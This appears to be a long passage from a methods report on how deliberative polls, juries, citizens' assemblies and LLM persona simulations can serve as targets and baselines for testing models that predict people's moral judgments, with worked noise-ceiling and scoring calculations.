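Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, show that people respond to the opinions of others even without hearing arguments. Their 2,159 participants judged everyday conflicts taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. After a first verdict, some participants saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, and then everyone answered again. Of those who saw this figure, 15.9% changed their verdict or lost confidence in it, compared with 5.3% of controls. Among participants who were not fully confident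 at first, 25.9% of those who saw the figure became more confident, compared with 8.6% of controls.

People in a discussion group inevitably learn how the other members divide, and this knowledge may cause some of the shift in any deliberative poll. Taking other people's opinions into account isn't necessarily irrational, but the moderators would be wrong to credit the whole shift to the arguments. They could measure the effect of knowing others' opinions by showing another group of members how the discussion groups voted, but not why.

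There is also evidence of herding, the tendency to adopt the majority's opinion, in trial juries. Jury discussions are secret, so Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2017), in *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations*, worked backwards from the final votes and the time each jury took in civil trials in Oregon and California. They built a simple simulation of a jury:

- Each minute, the simulation picks one juror at random, who may reconsider her opinion.
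- If she reconsiders, she adopts the majority opinion with a fixed probability and the minority opinion otherwise.
- The longer she has held her current opinion, the less likely she is to reconsider it.
- The jury can stop after any minute, and is more likely to do so when enough jurors agree for a verdict.

The simulation fitted the real votes and times best when jurors chose the majority opinion more than half the time. Removing either this tendency or the jurors' growing stubbornness made the fit clearly worse. Most versions in which jurors decided independently also fitted worse, although one fitted better for one set of long trials with twelve jurors. The tendency to follow the majority was stronger in juries of six than in juries of twelve, perhaps because a dissenter is more likely to have an ally in a larger jury.

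Burghardt and colleagues never observed a juror changing her mind, and "herding" may be too harsh a word for what they found. Jurors will also tend to join the majority if most of them reach the right conclusion early and explain it well to the rest, and the researchers can't use their simulation to distinguish this from pressure to conform.

Goyal and colleagues used a language model to label 6,232 statements from the transcripts of a third deliberative poll, which had 617 participants from US colleges and universities. Each statement was labelled as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When the average statement in a group was one point more supportive, the group's average opinion moved 1.60 points further towards support on a scale from 0 to 10. The average opinion of people who said nothing about the proposal, who on average made up 28% of a group, moved 1.19 points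 further. These listeners can't have been persuaded by their own statements, though they may have been swayed by the number of supporters they heard.

The link between support and opinion change was stronger when speakers justified their views, but not when they brought in new ideas. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that people adopt well-reasoned arguments. However, they measured justification only by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, and a moving anecdote may be a poor reason. They also acknowledge that their data can't establish cause and effect, partly because people may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken accordingly.

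Private final answers spare participants from having to disagree in front of the group, though the group can still influence them in other ways. The moderators could hold a public vote just before the private survey and compare the results. If 75% of participants raise their hands for post history and only 60% accept it in private, at least some of them agreed in public out of politeness.

### Which disagreements discussion settles

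Researchers often collect judgments for testing a model by paying workers to classify short texts online, rather than by bringing people together for a weekend with experts. Much research on discussion among such workers aims to increase accuracy. *Cicero* (2018), for example, presents a system in which workers argue over several turns about difficult tasks. But accuracy requires a correct answer, and the question of whether members approve of post history doesn't have one.

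In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) asked which disagreements discussion settles, a more useful question for the forum. They recruited 316 workers for one of two tasks. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, which is partly a matter of taste. The others used a written definition to judge whether a sentence stated that a certain person had lived or died in a certain place.

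Each worker first labelled ten texts alone. The system then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They discussed the text in a written chat under made-up names, and discussed it again an hour later. Each person then privately chose a final label or marked the case as "irresolvable", and saw the others' choices only at the end. The researchers counted a case as resolved if everyone still in the group chose the same label.

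Groups were less likely to resolve a case if their members attributed the disagreement to personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. Personal taste had the largest effect. If everyone in a group called a case subjective, the odds of resolving it were about a ninth as high as if nobody had. This figure may exaggerate the effect, because workers gave their reasons after the discussion, and people who have just failed to agree may call a question subjective to explain why.

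The moderators should expect the same with their own questions. If two members disagree about dose answers because one of them missed the words "usual dose range", a short chat will probably settle it. If they disagree because one values convenience and the other privacy, they may understand each other fully after talking and still give different answers. A model should then predict a split, and a procedure that continues until everyone agrees would erase the disagreement the moderators need to know about.

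Agreement was also more likely when one person wrote much more than another. The talkative worker may have had the better argument, or the others may have given up. The study's payments could have encouraged them to give up, because workers expected an extra 50 cents for each case in which the whole group chose the correct expert answer. "Irresolvable" could also count as the correct answer, but the researchers ended up paying the bonus to every group that agreed on a label.

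Dropout changed the groups as well. Only 78% of workers completed all the stages, and the researchers had to exclude 110 of 418 groups. In another 102, one worker had left and the remaining two disagreed. These pairs resolved their cases more often than complete groups did, but two people have fewer opinions to reconcile than three. Similarly, if forum members who felt outnumbered went home on Saturday evening, acceptance among those who stayed until Sunday could rise without anybody changing her mind. The moderators should ask everyone who leaves early to fill in the final survey anyway, and compare the first answers of the members who stayed with the first answers of everyone who came.

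### What assemblies and juries produce

Unlike a poll, a citizens' assembly can change the options. Its members might reject both versions of post history that the moderators offered and propose a third. But the moderators then get a text that perhaps 90 people agreed on, and may never learn what each of them thought of its parts.

The committee in Winterthur worked in stages. The organisers invited 300 randomly chosen residents, and 37 accepted. In September 2023 the committee agreed on its goals and criteria. An open call then brought in 134 proposals, of which 56 were shortlisted, and members used an online platform to mark the ones they approved of. In April 2024, 35 members met to distribute 381,500 Swiss francs.

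When only 12% of people accept an invitation, selection by lot doesn't guarantee a representative group. Of the 35 people at the final meeting, 22 were women and 13 were men. Organisers can correct this kind of imbalance by inviting more men, but they can't easily correct for people who care about culture being more likely to accept.

The committee allocated half the budget using the Method of Equal Shares and the other half through discussion. Equal Shares gives each voter an equal part of the money, which can go only to projects she voted for. It starts with the most popular project, and funds a project if its supporters' remaining shares can cover the cost. A group with unusual tastes can therefore fund a project that the majority would never choose. The committee funded 18 projects through the algorithm and 17 through discussion. A model that predicted every member's votes perfectly could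 still have got the list of funded projects wrong if it had assumed a different rule.

The voting rule matters just as much with three options. Suppose that in an assembly of 60 forum members, 27 want post history on unless a member switches it off, 21 want it off unless a member switches it on, and 12 want no such feature. Those 12 would rather have it off by default than on by default.

| Voting rule (all figures invented) | Verdict |
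|---|---|
| The option with the most first choices wins | On by default, with 27 of 60 votes |
| The top two options go to a run-off | Only if switched on, with 33 of 60 votes |
| The winner of the run-off also needs three-quarters of the votes | No feature, because 33 is fewer than 45 |

The opinions are the same in each row. Anyone who uses an assembly's verdict as a target has to give the model the voting rule too, or the model will score lower for not guessing the rule.

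A threshold can also influence what people say before the vote. In the trials that Burghardt and colleagues studied, a verdict required about three-quarters of the jurors to agree, and juries usually ended up with at least that many on one side. They took longest when the final vote was close to the threshold. In the best-fitting simulation, jurors usually became stubborn more slowly while the jury was too divided for a verdict. If real jurors behave like this, they partly adjust their opinions to what the rule requires.

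A group's verdict can differ from what its members think privately both before and after they meet. In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) had people judge moral dilemmas alone, then in groups of four or five, then alone again. Some of the dilemmas involved sacrificing one person to save several. The groups accepted harming someone for the greater good more often than their members did in either round of private answers, possibly because sharing a hard decision makes it less distressing. In the Japanese study by Hashimoto and colleagues, by contrast, the share of utilitarian answers fell after a group discussion.

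The studies used different people, dilemmas and procedures, so there is no reliable way to convert individual answers into group verdicts. But they show that members' views after discussion and the group's decision can be separate targets. If the forum's assembly votes to allow crisis alerts, some members may have accepted a responsibility as a group that they would refuse individually.

### Turning a verdict into test items

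Suppose the assembly recommends that "The assistant may read a member's old posts only if she has switched this on, and it must show her which posts it used." Someone has to work out what this recommendation implies for each specific behaviour before it can be compared with a model's predictions about which behaviours are acceptable.

| Behaviour the model has to judge | What the recommendation implies |
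|---|---|
| The assistant reads old posts unless the member switches this off | Not acceptable |
| The member has switched it on, and the assistant shows which posts it used | Acceptable |
| The member has switched it on, but the assistant doesn't show which posts it used | Not acceptable |
| The member has switched it on, and the assistant also reads posts she has deleted | Not settled |

In the last row, "old posts" might literally include deleted ones, but the assembly may never have thought about them. At least two people who weren't involved in the assembly should label the items separately, with "not settled" as a possible answer. If the labelers disagree, the moderators can ask the assembly's members what they meant. The moderators should leave unsettled items out of the score, since any label would be their own opinion rather than the assembly's.

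These items also overlap in what they test. A model that guesses the general idea ("ask first and be open about it") will get all three settled items right, and twenty more items from the same recommendation would add little information. It is fairer to give each recommendation the same weight, however many items it produces.

If 80% of the assembly voted for the recommendation, support for either half of it may still be lower than 80%. Some members may have disliked the duty to show the posts but accepted it as part of a compromise. In the vaccine policy that Konya and colleagues tested, at least one provision was much less popular than the policy as a whole.

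The simplest solution is to write most of the test items before the assembly meets and have its members answer them in private at the end, along with any new items their recommendation requires. The moderators then have each member's deliberated judgments on the same scale as the quick ratings, as well as the assembly's recommendation.

They could also ask the assembly for a rule that is easier to apply. In Chen and Zhang's procedure, groups look at how each member rated a disputed item, explain their criteria, and write a guideline for similar future items, without having to agree on a verdict for the item itself. An assembly that had written "Deleted posts count as private, whatever the member has switched on" would have settled the last row of the table and many other cases. Its guideline would still be a compromise between people who disagreed, so a model that follows it has not learned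 what any particular member thinks.

### Group statements from the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, produces yet another kind of group result. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) designed it to help people with different views find common ground. Participants don't need to talk to each other, because the system works with what they write:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
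2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in an election.
4. The members rank the most successful drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements from the criticisms, and the members rank those and choose between the old winner and the new one.

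A round takes about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed the system's statements more than statements by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

Most members of a group can endorse a statement while still disagreeing about the question it addresses. Suppose half the members accept post history and half reject it. The system might write, "The assistant should be as helpful as possible, but members must stay in control of their own posts." Perhaps 90% would endorse this sentence, because each side can read its own position into it. A model that predicts 50% acceptance of post history is still right and should not be scored against the 90%.

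The Habermas Machine at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, but after the round of criticism it gave the minority more than its proportional share. This may be a good way to find a statement that everyone can live with, but it makes the statement a worse guide to how many people hold each view.

Another problem with treating such a statement as ground truth is that the system chose it by predicting what the members would prefer, which is the kind of task the forum's model has to perform. If the forum's model agrees with the final statement, this may only show that two language models make similar guesses. The members' own rankings don't have this weakness, because people produced them. They are suited to testing whether a model can predict which wording a group will prefer. To find out whether members accept post history, the moderators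 still have to ask each of them privately, after the last round, about the feature itself.

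## Calculating how well any model could score on each target

Suppose a model predicts whether each forum member accepts post history and gets 88% of the held-out answers right. The other 12% may come from flaws in the model or from members who would have answered differently the next day. To tell which, the moderators need the noise ceiling, the score that a perfect model would get. The calculation depends on whether the target is one person's answers, an average, or the result of a discussion.

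### One member's answers

Take a member who has a settled view on post history but gives the opposite answer with probability q, perhaps because she misreads the question. If the moderators ask her twice, her answers match when she gives her usual answer both times or the opposite answer both times:

probability that two answers agree = (1 − q)² + q² = 1 − 2q(1 − q)

A model that knows her settled view is right whenever she gives her usual answer:

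ceiling = 1 − q

With q = 0.1, her two answers agree 82% of the time, but the model is right 90% of the time. The model does better because its prediction contains no random error, whereas either of her answers may be a slip.

A model's accuracy can therefore exceed test-retest agreement, although researchers sometimes divide by that agreement as if it were the maximum. Here, a perfect model's accuracy of 0.90 divided by the agreement of 0.82 is 1.10, or 110% of the supposed maximum.

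Richie, Grover and Tsui demonstrated this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (2022). Two simulated annotators labelled items using the same probabilities, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the model's average F1 score against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. (F1 combines the share of "yes" labels that are right with the share of true "yes" items that are labelled "yes".) Because the annotators used the same probabilities, the result also holds for one person who labels everything twice. The model still tended to score higher in runs where the annotators agreed more.

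To get from agreement to the ceiling, let d be the share of repeated questions on which people change their answers, and solve for q:

q = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) ÷ 2

If d is 0.18 and everyone wavers equally, q is 0.1 and the ceiling is 90%. But people did not waver equally in the kidney decisions that Boerstler and colleagues studied. Suppose instead that 36% of members answer by coin flip and the rest never change their answers. Half of the coin-flippers change their answers, so d is again 0.18. No model can be expected to predict more than half of the coin-flippers' answers correctly, so the ceiling is 64% + 18% = 82%.

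The ceiling on a model's score lies between test-retest agreement and the value from the formula. In the moderators' earlier wording test, 12 of the 100 members who saw the same question twice changed their answers, which puts the ceiling between 88% and about 94%. The model that got 88% right could therefore be anywhere from 0 to about 6 points below the ceiling. Asking the same members a third and fourth time would narrow the range by showing which of them tend to change their answers.

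The estimated ceiling also depends on how long members wait before being asked the same question again. It could be too high after an hour, because members may remember their first answers, and too low after a year, because some will have changed their minds for good reasons.

For reflected judgments, the moderators have to compare two reflected answers from each member, for example one from straight after the briefing and one from two weeks later. The difference between a member's quick rating and her reflected judgment is a shift, and counting it as random error would give the wrong ceiling for both targets.

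### Normalised accuracy

One of the best-known scores for simulated individuals came from dividing raw accuracy by test-retest agreement. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and had a language model imitate each person from the transcript. Their original result was 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is normalised. The simulations were 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later, so they got fewer than 85% of the answers right.

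The paper's current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the unadjusted figures. The last column shows those figures divided by the participants' own agreement of 79.5%.

| How the answers were predicted | Correct answers | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
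| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% |

Predicting the most common answer for everybody requires no knowledge of any individual and still has a normalised accuracy of 75%, which makes the interview simulations' 87% less impressive. The simulations closed half the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, and adding survey answers raised this to two-thirds.

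Here too, the maximum score can be higher than the 79.5% agreement between participants' two answers. If someone gives her usual answer with probability p, her two answers agree with probability at least p², so p can't be more than the square root of the agreement. A model that knew everyone's usual answer would score between 79.5% and 89%, provided that the two answers varied independently. The best model's 75.2% is therefore between 84% and 95% of the maximum.

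Work since the original result has also examined whether simulated individuals resemble the specific people they are based on or just a typical person. Park and colleagues found that simulations built from demographics agreed with a generic simulation, which had no information about the person, on 75% of answers, but with the actual person on only 61%. Simulations built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation on 64% and with the person on 73%. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people's writing with text from simulations of them, called "digital twins". People's wording was only slightly closer to their own twin's than to a random twin's.

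Success on attitude questions did not carry over to behaviour. In five economic games with real money, the simulations built from interviews and survey answers predicted people's choices with an error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated survey answers also varied less than the participants' real answers, with 87% of the spread.

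### Averages and shares

Averaging cancels out much of the random variation in individual answers. Suppose the forum's moderators collect ratings of many behaviours from k members and want to predict the average rating of each. Let r be the reliability of a single rater, which is the correlation one would expect between two members' ratings of the same behaviours. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of the average:

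reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 10, the reliability is 2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.71, so the averages from two separate groups of ten members would correlate at about 0.71. A model that predicted the true average for every behaviour exactly would do better, because only the members' averages would contain random error. Its correlation with the ten-person averages would be the square root of the reliability, about 0.85, which is the ceiling. With 50 members, the reliability would be 0.93 and the ceiling 0.96.

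The formula can also give a target's minimum reliability from a model's score. In the study of everyday norms by Strimling and colleagues, GPT-5 explained 91% of the variation in the average ratings, so those averages must have had a reliability of roughly 0.91 or more. If 50 people rated each scenario, a single-rater reliability of about 0.17 would have been enough to reach 0.91, so the average can be highly predictable even if any two people agree rather little.

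Spearman's correction for unreliability uses the same square root to estimate what a correlation would be without random error. On survey questions with ordered answers, predictions from Park and colleagues' best simulations correlated at 0.64 with people's answers, which had a retest correlation of 0.76. Dividing 0.64 by √0.76 gives 0.73. Park and colleagues also allowed for small differences between repeated runs of the simulations, which raised the result to 0.74.

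A ceiling for one set of questions may be wrong for another. If the moderators test twenty versions of post history that all have between 25% and 35% support, random variation will obscure the small real differences, so the ceiling will be low. Adding a few behaviours that everybody detests would raise the ceiling sharply, even though members' answers would be no steadier.

Correlation also ignores the level of the predictions. A model that overestimated every acceptance rate by 20 points would have a perfect correlation, but the moderators need the percentages themselves. For a share p in a random sample of n people, even a model that knew the true share would typically miss the sample's share by about

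0.8 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If 30% of all members accept post history, a model that predicts exactly 30% would still miss the result from a sample of 200 by an average of 2.6 points. For the four behaviours in the forum's first test, the average miss would be 2.4 points, so a perfect model would score about 90 on the *SimBench* scale instead of 100. The forum's model scored 71 and missed by 6.5 points, a larger miss than chance is likely to explain.

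### One verdict for all members

An assistant that must behave the same way towards everyone needs a single verdict on each behaviour, "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Researchers often score such verdicts against the majority vote of a few raters. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) advise scoring each verdict against each rater separately and averaging the scores.

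Their argument starts from a case in which, for every item, 60% of people would say yes and a model always says yes. The model agrees with 60% of individual answers. It agrees with the majority vote of three random raters 65% of the time, and with more raters this approaches 100%, even though 40% of people still disagree with the model on each item.

It can also put two models in the wrong order. In an invented example, 55% of members accept each of three behaviours and 10% accept each of two others. Model A calls everything acceptable, and model B calls everything unacceptable. Scored against the majority of all members, A is right on three behaviours and B on two. Scored against individual members, B agrees with 63% of judgments and A with 37%.

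The advice doesn't suit every task. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a matter of fact, so researchers should score a model against biopsy results, however many radiologists disagree. When a fact exists but nobody can check it, and mistakes do equal harm on obvious and borderline cases, Resnick and colleagues find that theory can't justify any panel size. Neither exception applies to members' approval of post history, because it has no correct answer.

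Scoring against each rater also penalises a model more for mistakes on clear cases. Calling crisis alerts unacceptable contradicts 90% of members, while calling dose answers unacceptable contradicts only 52%. Some evidence suggests that people judge mistakes in a similar way. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, showed 225 participants the output of invented classifiers that sorted sentences by topic. Three of the classifiers were equally accurate, at 73%, but made mistakes on sentences of different difficulty. Mistakes lowered participants' estimates of a classifier's accuracy less when the sentences were harder for people to classify.

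A model that gives a single verdict on each behaviour scores highest by matching the majority. In the forum's first test, 52%, 78% and 90% of members accepted the first three behaviours and 70% rejected post history, so the highest possible score for such a model is the average of these figures, 72.5%. A model that predicts each member's answer separately can score well above this, because it can also predict the minority's answers correctly.

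### Disagreement deconvolution

The remaining 27.5% mixes members who really disagree with members who gave an unusual answer that day. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to remove the unusual answers. They want to score a model against each person's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. The method has four steps:

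1. Use people who labelled the same item twice to estimate q, with the formula given earlier. Do this separately for items with different levels of disagreement, because people tend to waver more on contested ones.
2. Adjust the share of people who chose each label. With two labels, the adjusted share is (observed share − q) ÷ (1 − 2q), or zero if that would be negative.
3. Draw about ten new labels per item at random from the adjusted shares.
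4. Score the model against each of the new labels.

For post history, the observed acceptance rate was 30% and q was about 0.064, so the adjusted rate is 27%. Under the earlier assumption that everyone who wavers is flipping a coin, the same data gave 24%.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million online comments, which people had labelled as toxic or not toxic. They tested a real model and an imaginary one that always predicts the majority label.

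| Measure | Majority predictor, before | Majority predictor, after | Real model, before | Real model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 1.00 | 0.734 | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.774 | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.494 | 0.827 | 0.499 |

ROC AUC is the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the model flags. The correction "from .95 to .73 ROC AUC" in the paper's abstract compares a published model with the majority predictor. The real model in the table scores 0.973 before the correction and 0.726 after it.

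Gordon and colleagues treat the majority predictor's scores as the best any model could get. This is true for accuracy, but other models can score higher on recall and ROC AUC. Flagging every comment gives perfect recall, and ranking comments by how many people find them toxic can give a higher ROC AUC than only answering yes or no. After the adjustment, the majority predictor's accuracy was 62.6% for judging whether articles are credible and 99.7% for picking the right meaning of an ambiguous word. The credibility figure is low mostly because people disagree with each other, which better models can't change.

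The method depends heavily on q. When Gordon and colleagues estimated q for the toxic comments without repeated labels, by looking for patterns in how people label, the majority predictor's ROC AUC was 0.806 instead of 0.734. They also checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, and the adjustment moved the accuracy score only 27% closer to the score against people's most frequent answers. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives a model credit only for a person's more frequent verdict, even though an ambivalent person might be content with either.

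### How many raters a model is worth

A model's score can also be expressed as a number of people. Resnick and colleagues define a model's rater equivalence as the smallest panel of human raters whose combined judgment predicts another rater's answer as well as the model does.

To calculate rater equivalence for the forum, the moderators would hold back one member's answer on each behaviour and predict it from the answers of a panel of one, two, three or more other members. They would repeat this with many random selections and plot the panel's average score against its size. The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which this curve reaches the model's score. It may not be a whole number. For example, an equivalence of 1.96 corresponds to a panel with two raters for 96% of the items and one rater for the rest.

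The moderators have to combine the panel's answers sensibly. If members approve of most behaviours, the moderators should not predict that everybody rejects crisis alerts just because a one-member panel does. Bad predictions from the panel make the model appear to match a larger panel than it does. Resnick and colleagues therefore use the whole dataset to estimate how likely the next rater is to say yes, given the panel's answers so far.

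*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) shows how much the result can depend on the measure. The researchers had 20 people label each of 8,000 Wikipedia comments as a personal attack or not. They used ten people's labels as the target and predicted it from the labels of up to ten others.

| Predictor | ROC AUC (× 100) | Rank correlation with the share who saw an attack (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
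| 1 person | 88.5 | 53.6 |
| 3 people | 95.5 | 64.8 |
| 5 people | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| 10 people | 98.5 | 71.1 |
| The model | 97.2 | 66.0 |

Wulczyn and colleagues say their model is as good as three people. It beat three people on both measures, but it matched five on ROC AUC and fell short of five on rank correlation. They also note that they knew little about their labellers, whose idea of a personal attack may differ from that of the Wikipedia community. The model might therefore match fewer regular editors than labellers.

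Rater equivalence assumes that people judge independently. With deliberated judgments, a panel from the held-back member's own discussion group would have an unfair advantage, because its members heard the same conversation. The moderators should choose the panel from other groups.

### Answers after group discussion

Because people in a discussion group influence each other, their answers count for less than the same number from strangers. Survey statisticians calculate how much less with the design effect:

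design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the size of each group, and r is now the correlation between the final answers of two people in the same group. The effective sample size is the number of participants divided by the design effect. For 240 people in groups of 12 with r = 0.05, the design effect is 1.55, so the sample is equivalent to about 155 independent people. The margin of error for an acceptance rate near 50% grows from about 6 percentage points to about 8.

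A group of any size counts as at most 1 ÷ r people, which is 20 in this example. Organisers who can recruit more participants therefore learn more by adding groups than by enlarging existing ones. If they assign people to groups at random, r should be close to zero in the survey before the discussion. A clearly higher value afterwards shows how much the groups have diverged.

The design effect covers only differences between groups at the same event. Suppose one persuasive expert raised acceptance by ten points in all 20 groups. The groups would differ from each other no more than before, so the calculation would miss her influence. To find out how much the result depends on the experts and the briefing, the moderators would need to run a second weekend with different experts, a different briefing and a fresh sample of members.

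Calculating the highest possible score for predictions about individual participants also requires asking them the same questions again some weeks after the event. The control group's answers can't be used for this, because discussing a question may make people's answers more or less stable.

A single joint verdict from a citizens' assembly doesn't show how often other assemblies would reach the same verdict. This is true even of a unanimous vote, because the members persuaded each other and another assembly might have reached the opposite view. The moderators could estimate the rate of agreement only by running parallel assemblies, with separately drawn members and no contact between assemblies.

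The formulas for one member's answers also apply to an assembly's verdicts. Suppose two parallel assemblies judge the same 20 behaviours and disagree about four of them (invented figures). Then d = 0.2, and the ceiling for a model that predicts an assembly's verdicts is between 80% and 89%. This estimate is rough, because four disagreements out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. It is rougher still if many of the behaviours fall under the same recommendation.

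A second assembly may cost as much as the first, so the moderators may have to report the model's score without a ceiling. They shouldn't use one calculated from the quick ratings, because those measure how consistent individual members are, not how often two assemblies would agree.

### Repeatable answers to the wrong question

A high ceiling shows that a target is repeatable, but it may still be the wrong target. Suppose the lawyer's briefing led 95% of one group to reject post history, and the developers' briefing led 95% of another to accept it. If nearly everyone gave the same answer two weeks later, both targets would have a ceiling close to 100%. Dropping every member who wavers would also raise a target's ceiling without making it more representative.

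A large sample can mislead in the same way. With quick ratings from 5,000 members, the acceptance rate for post history would have almost no random error, and a model that predicted 30% could match it exactly. But if the moderators want to know what members would accept after hearing the arguments, and 60% would accept the feature after a weekend of discussion, the model is wrong by 30 points. A deliberative poll with a margin of error of 8 points would be far more useful to them.

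## Testing whether a model can predict how deliberation changes opinion

When testing a model on deliberated judgments, the moderators need a baseline as well as a noise ceiling. Participants in a deliberative poll answer the same questions before and after deliberating, so their first answers can serve as a baseline prediction of their final ones. If a model can't beat that baseline, an ordinary survey would predict the final answers at least as well.

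### Three routes and one baseline

Researchers can ask a model directly what members will think after a discussion, or give it the members' first answers and ask how far these will shift. They can also simulate the discussion with agents, language models that each play one participant. The agents exchange arguments, and the researchers then ask each agent for its final opinion.

All three routes have to beat the same baseline, which predicts that nobody's opinion changes. This baseline is harder to beat when predicting average opinion than when predicting individual opinions. In the 21 deliberative polls described earlier, it would have been off by about 9 points out of 100 for the average opinion and about 20 for individual opinions. In the Japanese pension poll, it would have been off by 40 points.

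Suppose the forum's moderators hold a weekend of discussion on all four behaviours.

| Behaviour (all figures invented) | Accept before | Accept after | Model predicts | "Nobody changes" misses by | Model misses by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose answers | 52% | 61% | 58% | 9 | 3 |
| Public corrections | 78% | 76% | 70% | 2 | 6 |
| Crisis alerts | 90% | 84% | 88% | 6 | 4 |
| Post history | 30% | 60% | 45% | 30 | 15 |

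They can turn the misses into a skill score:

skill = 1 − (model's average miss ÷ baseline's average miss)

Here the skill score is 1 − 7 ÷ 11.75, or about 0.40, so the model removes 40% of the baseline's error. A score below 0 would mean the moderators should ignore the model. Without post history, the score drops to 0.24. The model predicts the right direction all four times, but it does worse than the baseline for public corrections because it predicts a fall of 8 points and the actual fall is 2.

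*Change My View?* (2026) scores forecasts about individuals in a similar way. A language model reads a post and a reply, then rates from 1 to 10 how likely the poster is to change their mind. The researchers convert the rating into a probability and compare its squared error with that of a forecast that gives every poster the same average probability.

Predictions about individuals need a second baseline too, because extreme answers tend to soften even in control groups. A model can therefore beat the "nobody changes" baseline by predicting that every extreme answer will move towards the middle, without capturing any effect of deliberation. The moderators should check that the model also beats a prediction based on how the control group's answers changed.

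The regression that Goyal and colleagues fitted to their poll of college students is a simple version of the shift route. It uses a group's starting opinion and the support that speakers expressed to predict the group's average change in opinion. A group that began one point more favourable than average moved about 0.46 points further towards opposition, while more support from speakers shifted groups the other way. Speakers' support is known only after they have spoken, so a model would also have to predict the conversation to forecast a shift in advance.

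The moderators also need to hold out whole questions or events, not just some of the participants. A model given the final answers of half the participants already has the information that acceptance of post history rose to 60%, so it will seem to predict the shift among the other half.

### Korean personas and national surveys

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, tested the simulation approach from start to finish. They first checked whether the agents' initial opinions matched those of the public they represented.

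The study used 640 personas from a collection based on Korean census data. Each persona has an age, sex, region, education, occupation, household and short life story. A language model played each persona in turn and chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the country's low birth rate. The real answers came from two national surveys, with 3,008 and 2,800 respondents.

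Personas played by GPT-6-sol, the OpenAI model that the researchers used most, were off by 31 percentage points on average. All of them put flexible work for parents ahead of higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of real respondents. Only 11% of the personas preferred tax benefits to cash support, compared with 56% of real respondents. The six models in the study were off by 23 to 31 points, while predicting an even split on every question would have been off by only 9.

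Giving GPT-6-sol a persona with four demographic facts reduced its error from 41 points to 30, but the full life story didn't reduce it further (31 points). In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, such as older and younger people, the model predicted the direction of the difference correctly 49 times and reversed it 51 times.

The format could explain part of the gap, since the original surveys let people rank their top choices among several options. Jang and colleagues therefore gave the personas the original questionnaire as well, and the average gap was still 31 points on the seven questions they could compare. The personas' answers to this questionnaire were also more alike than those of real respondents. On three environmental questions, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8%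 for two real respondents with the same characteristics.

### Agents that change their minds alone

Starting opinions might matter less if discussion changed the agents as it changes people. To test whether it did, Jang and colleagues put agents in groups of six, usually with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and answered the question privately after each round. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides. Most groups that started evenly split ended with a clear majority.

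This apparent persuasion may not depend on the agents reading one another's arguments. The researchers also ran what they call a sealed monologue, in which the same agents wrote three rounds of statements without seeing one another's, and the rooms ended in nearly the same place as after a debate. On housing policy, for example, an average of 5.70 of the six GPT-6-sol agents favoured the first position after a debate and 5.55 after monologues. In five of the six models, the average difference across questions was reliably smaller than half an agent per room.

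The agents did influence each other to some extent. Individual rooms differed more between debate and monologue than between two runs of the monologue, by about 0.3 agents for GPT-6-sol. Most of this difference came from the one question that had divided its personas from the start. Asking again without letting the agents write anything changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the rooms close to an even split. Most of the one-sided movement therefore seems to come from agents reading their own earlier statements.

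People behaved differently in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Those who had written down their thoughts on their own had shifted more than twice as far after the discussion as before it. The tasks and scales differ too much for an exact comparison.

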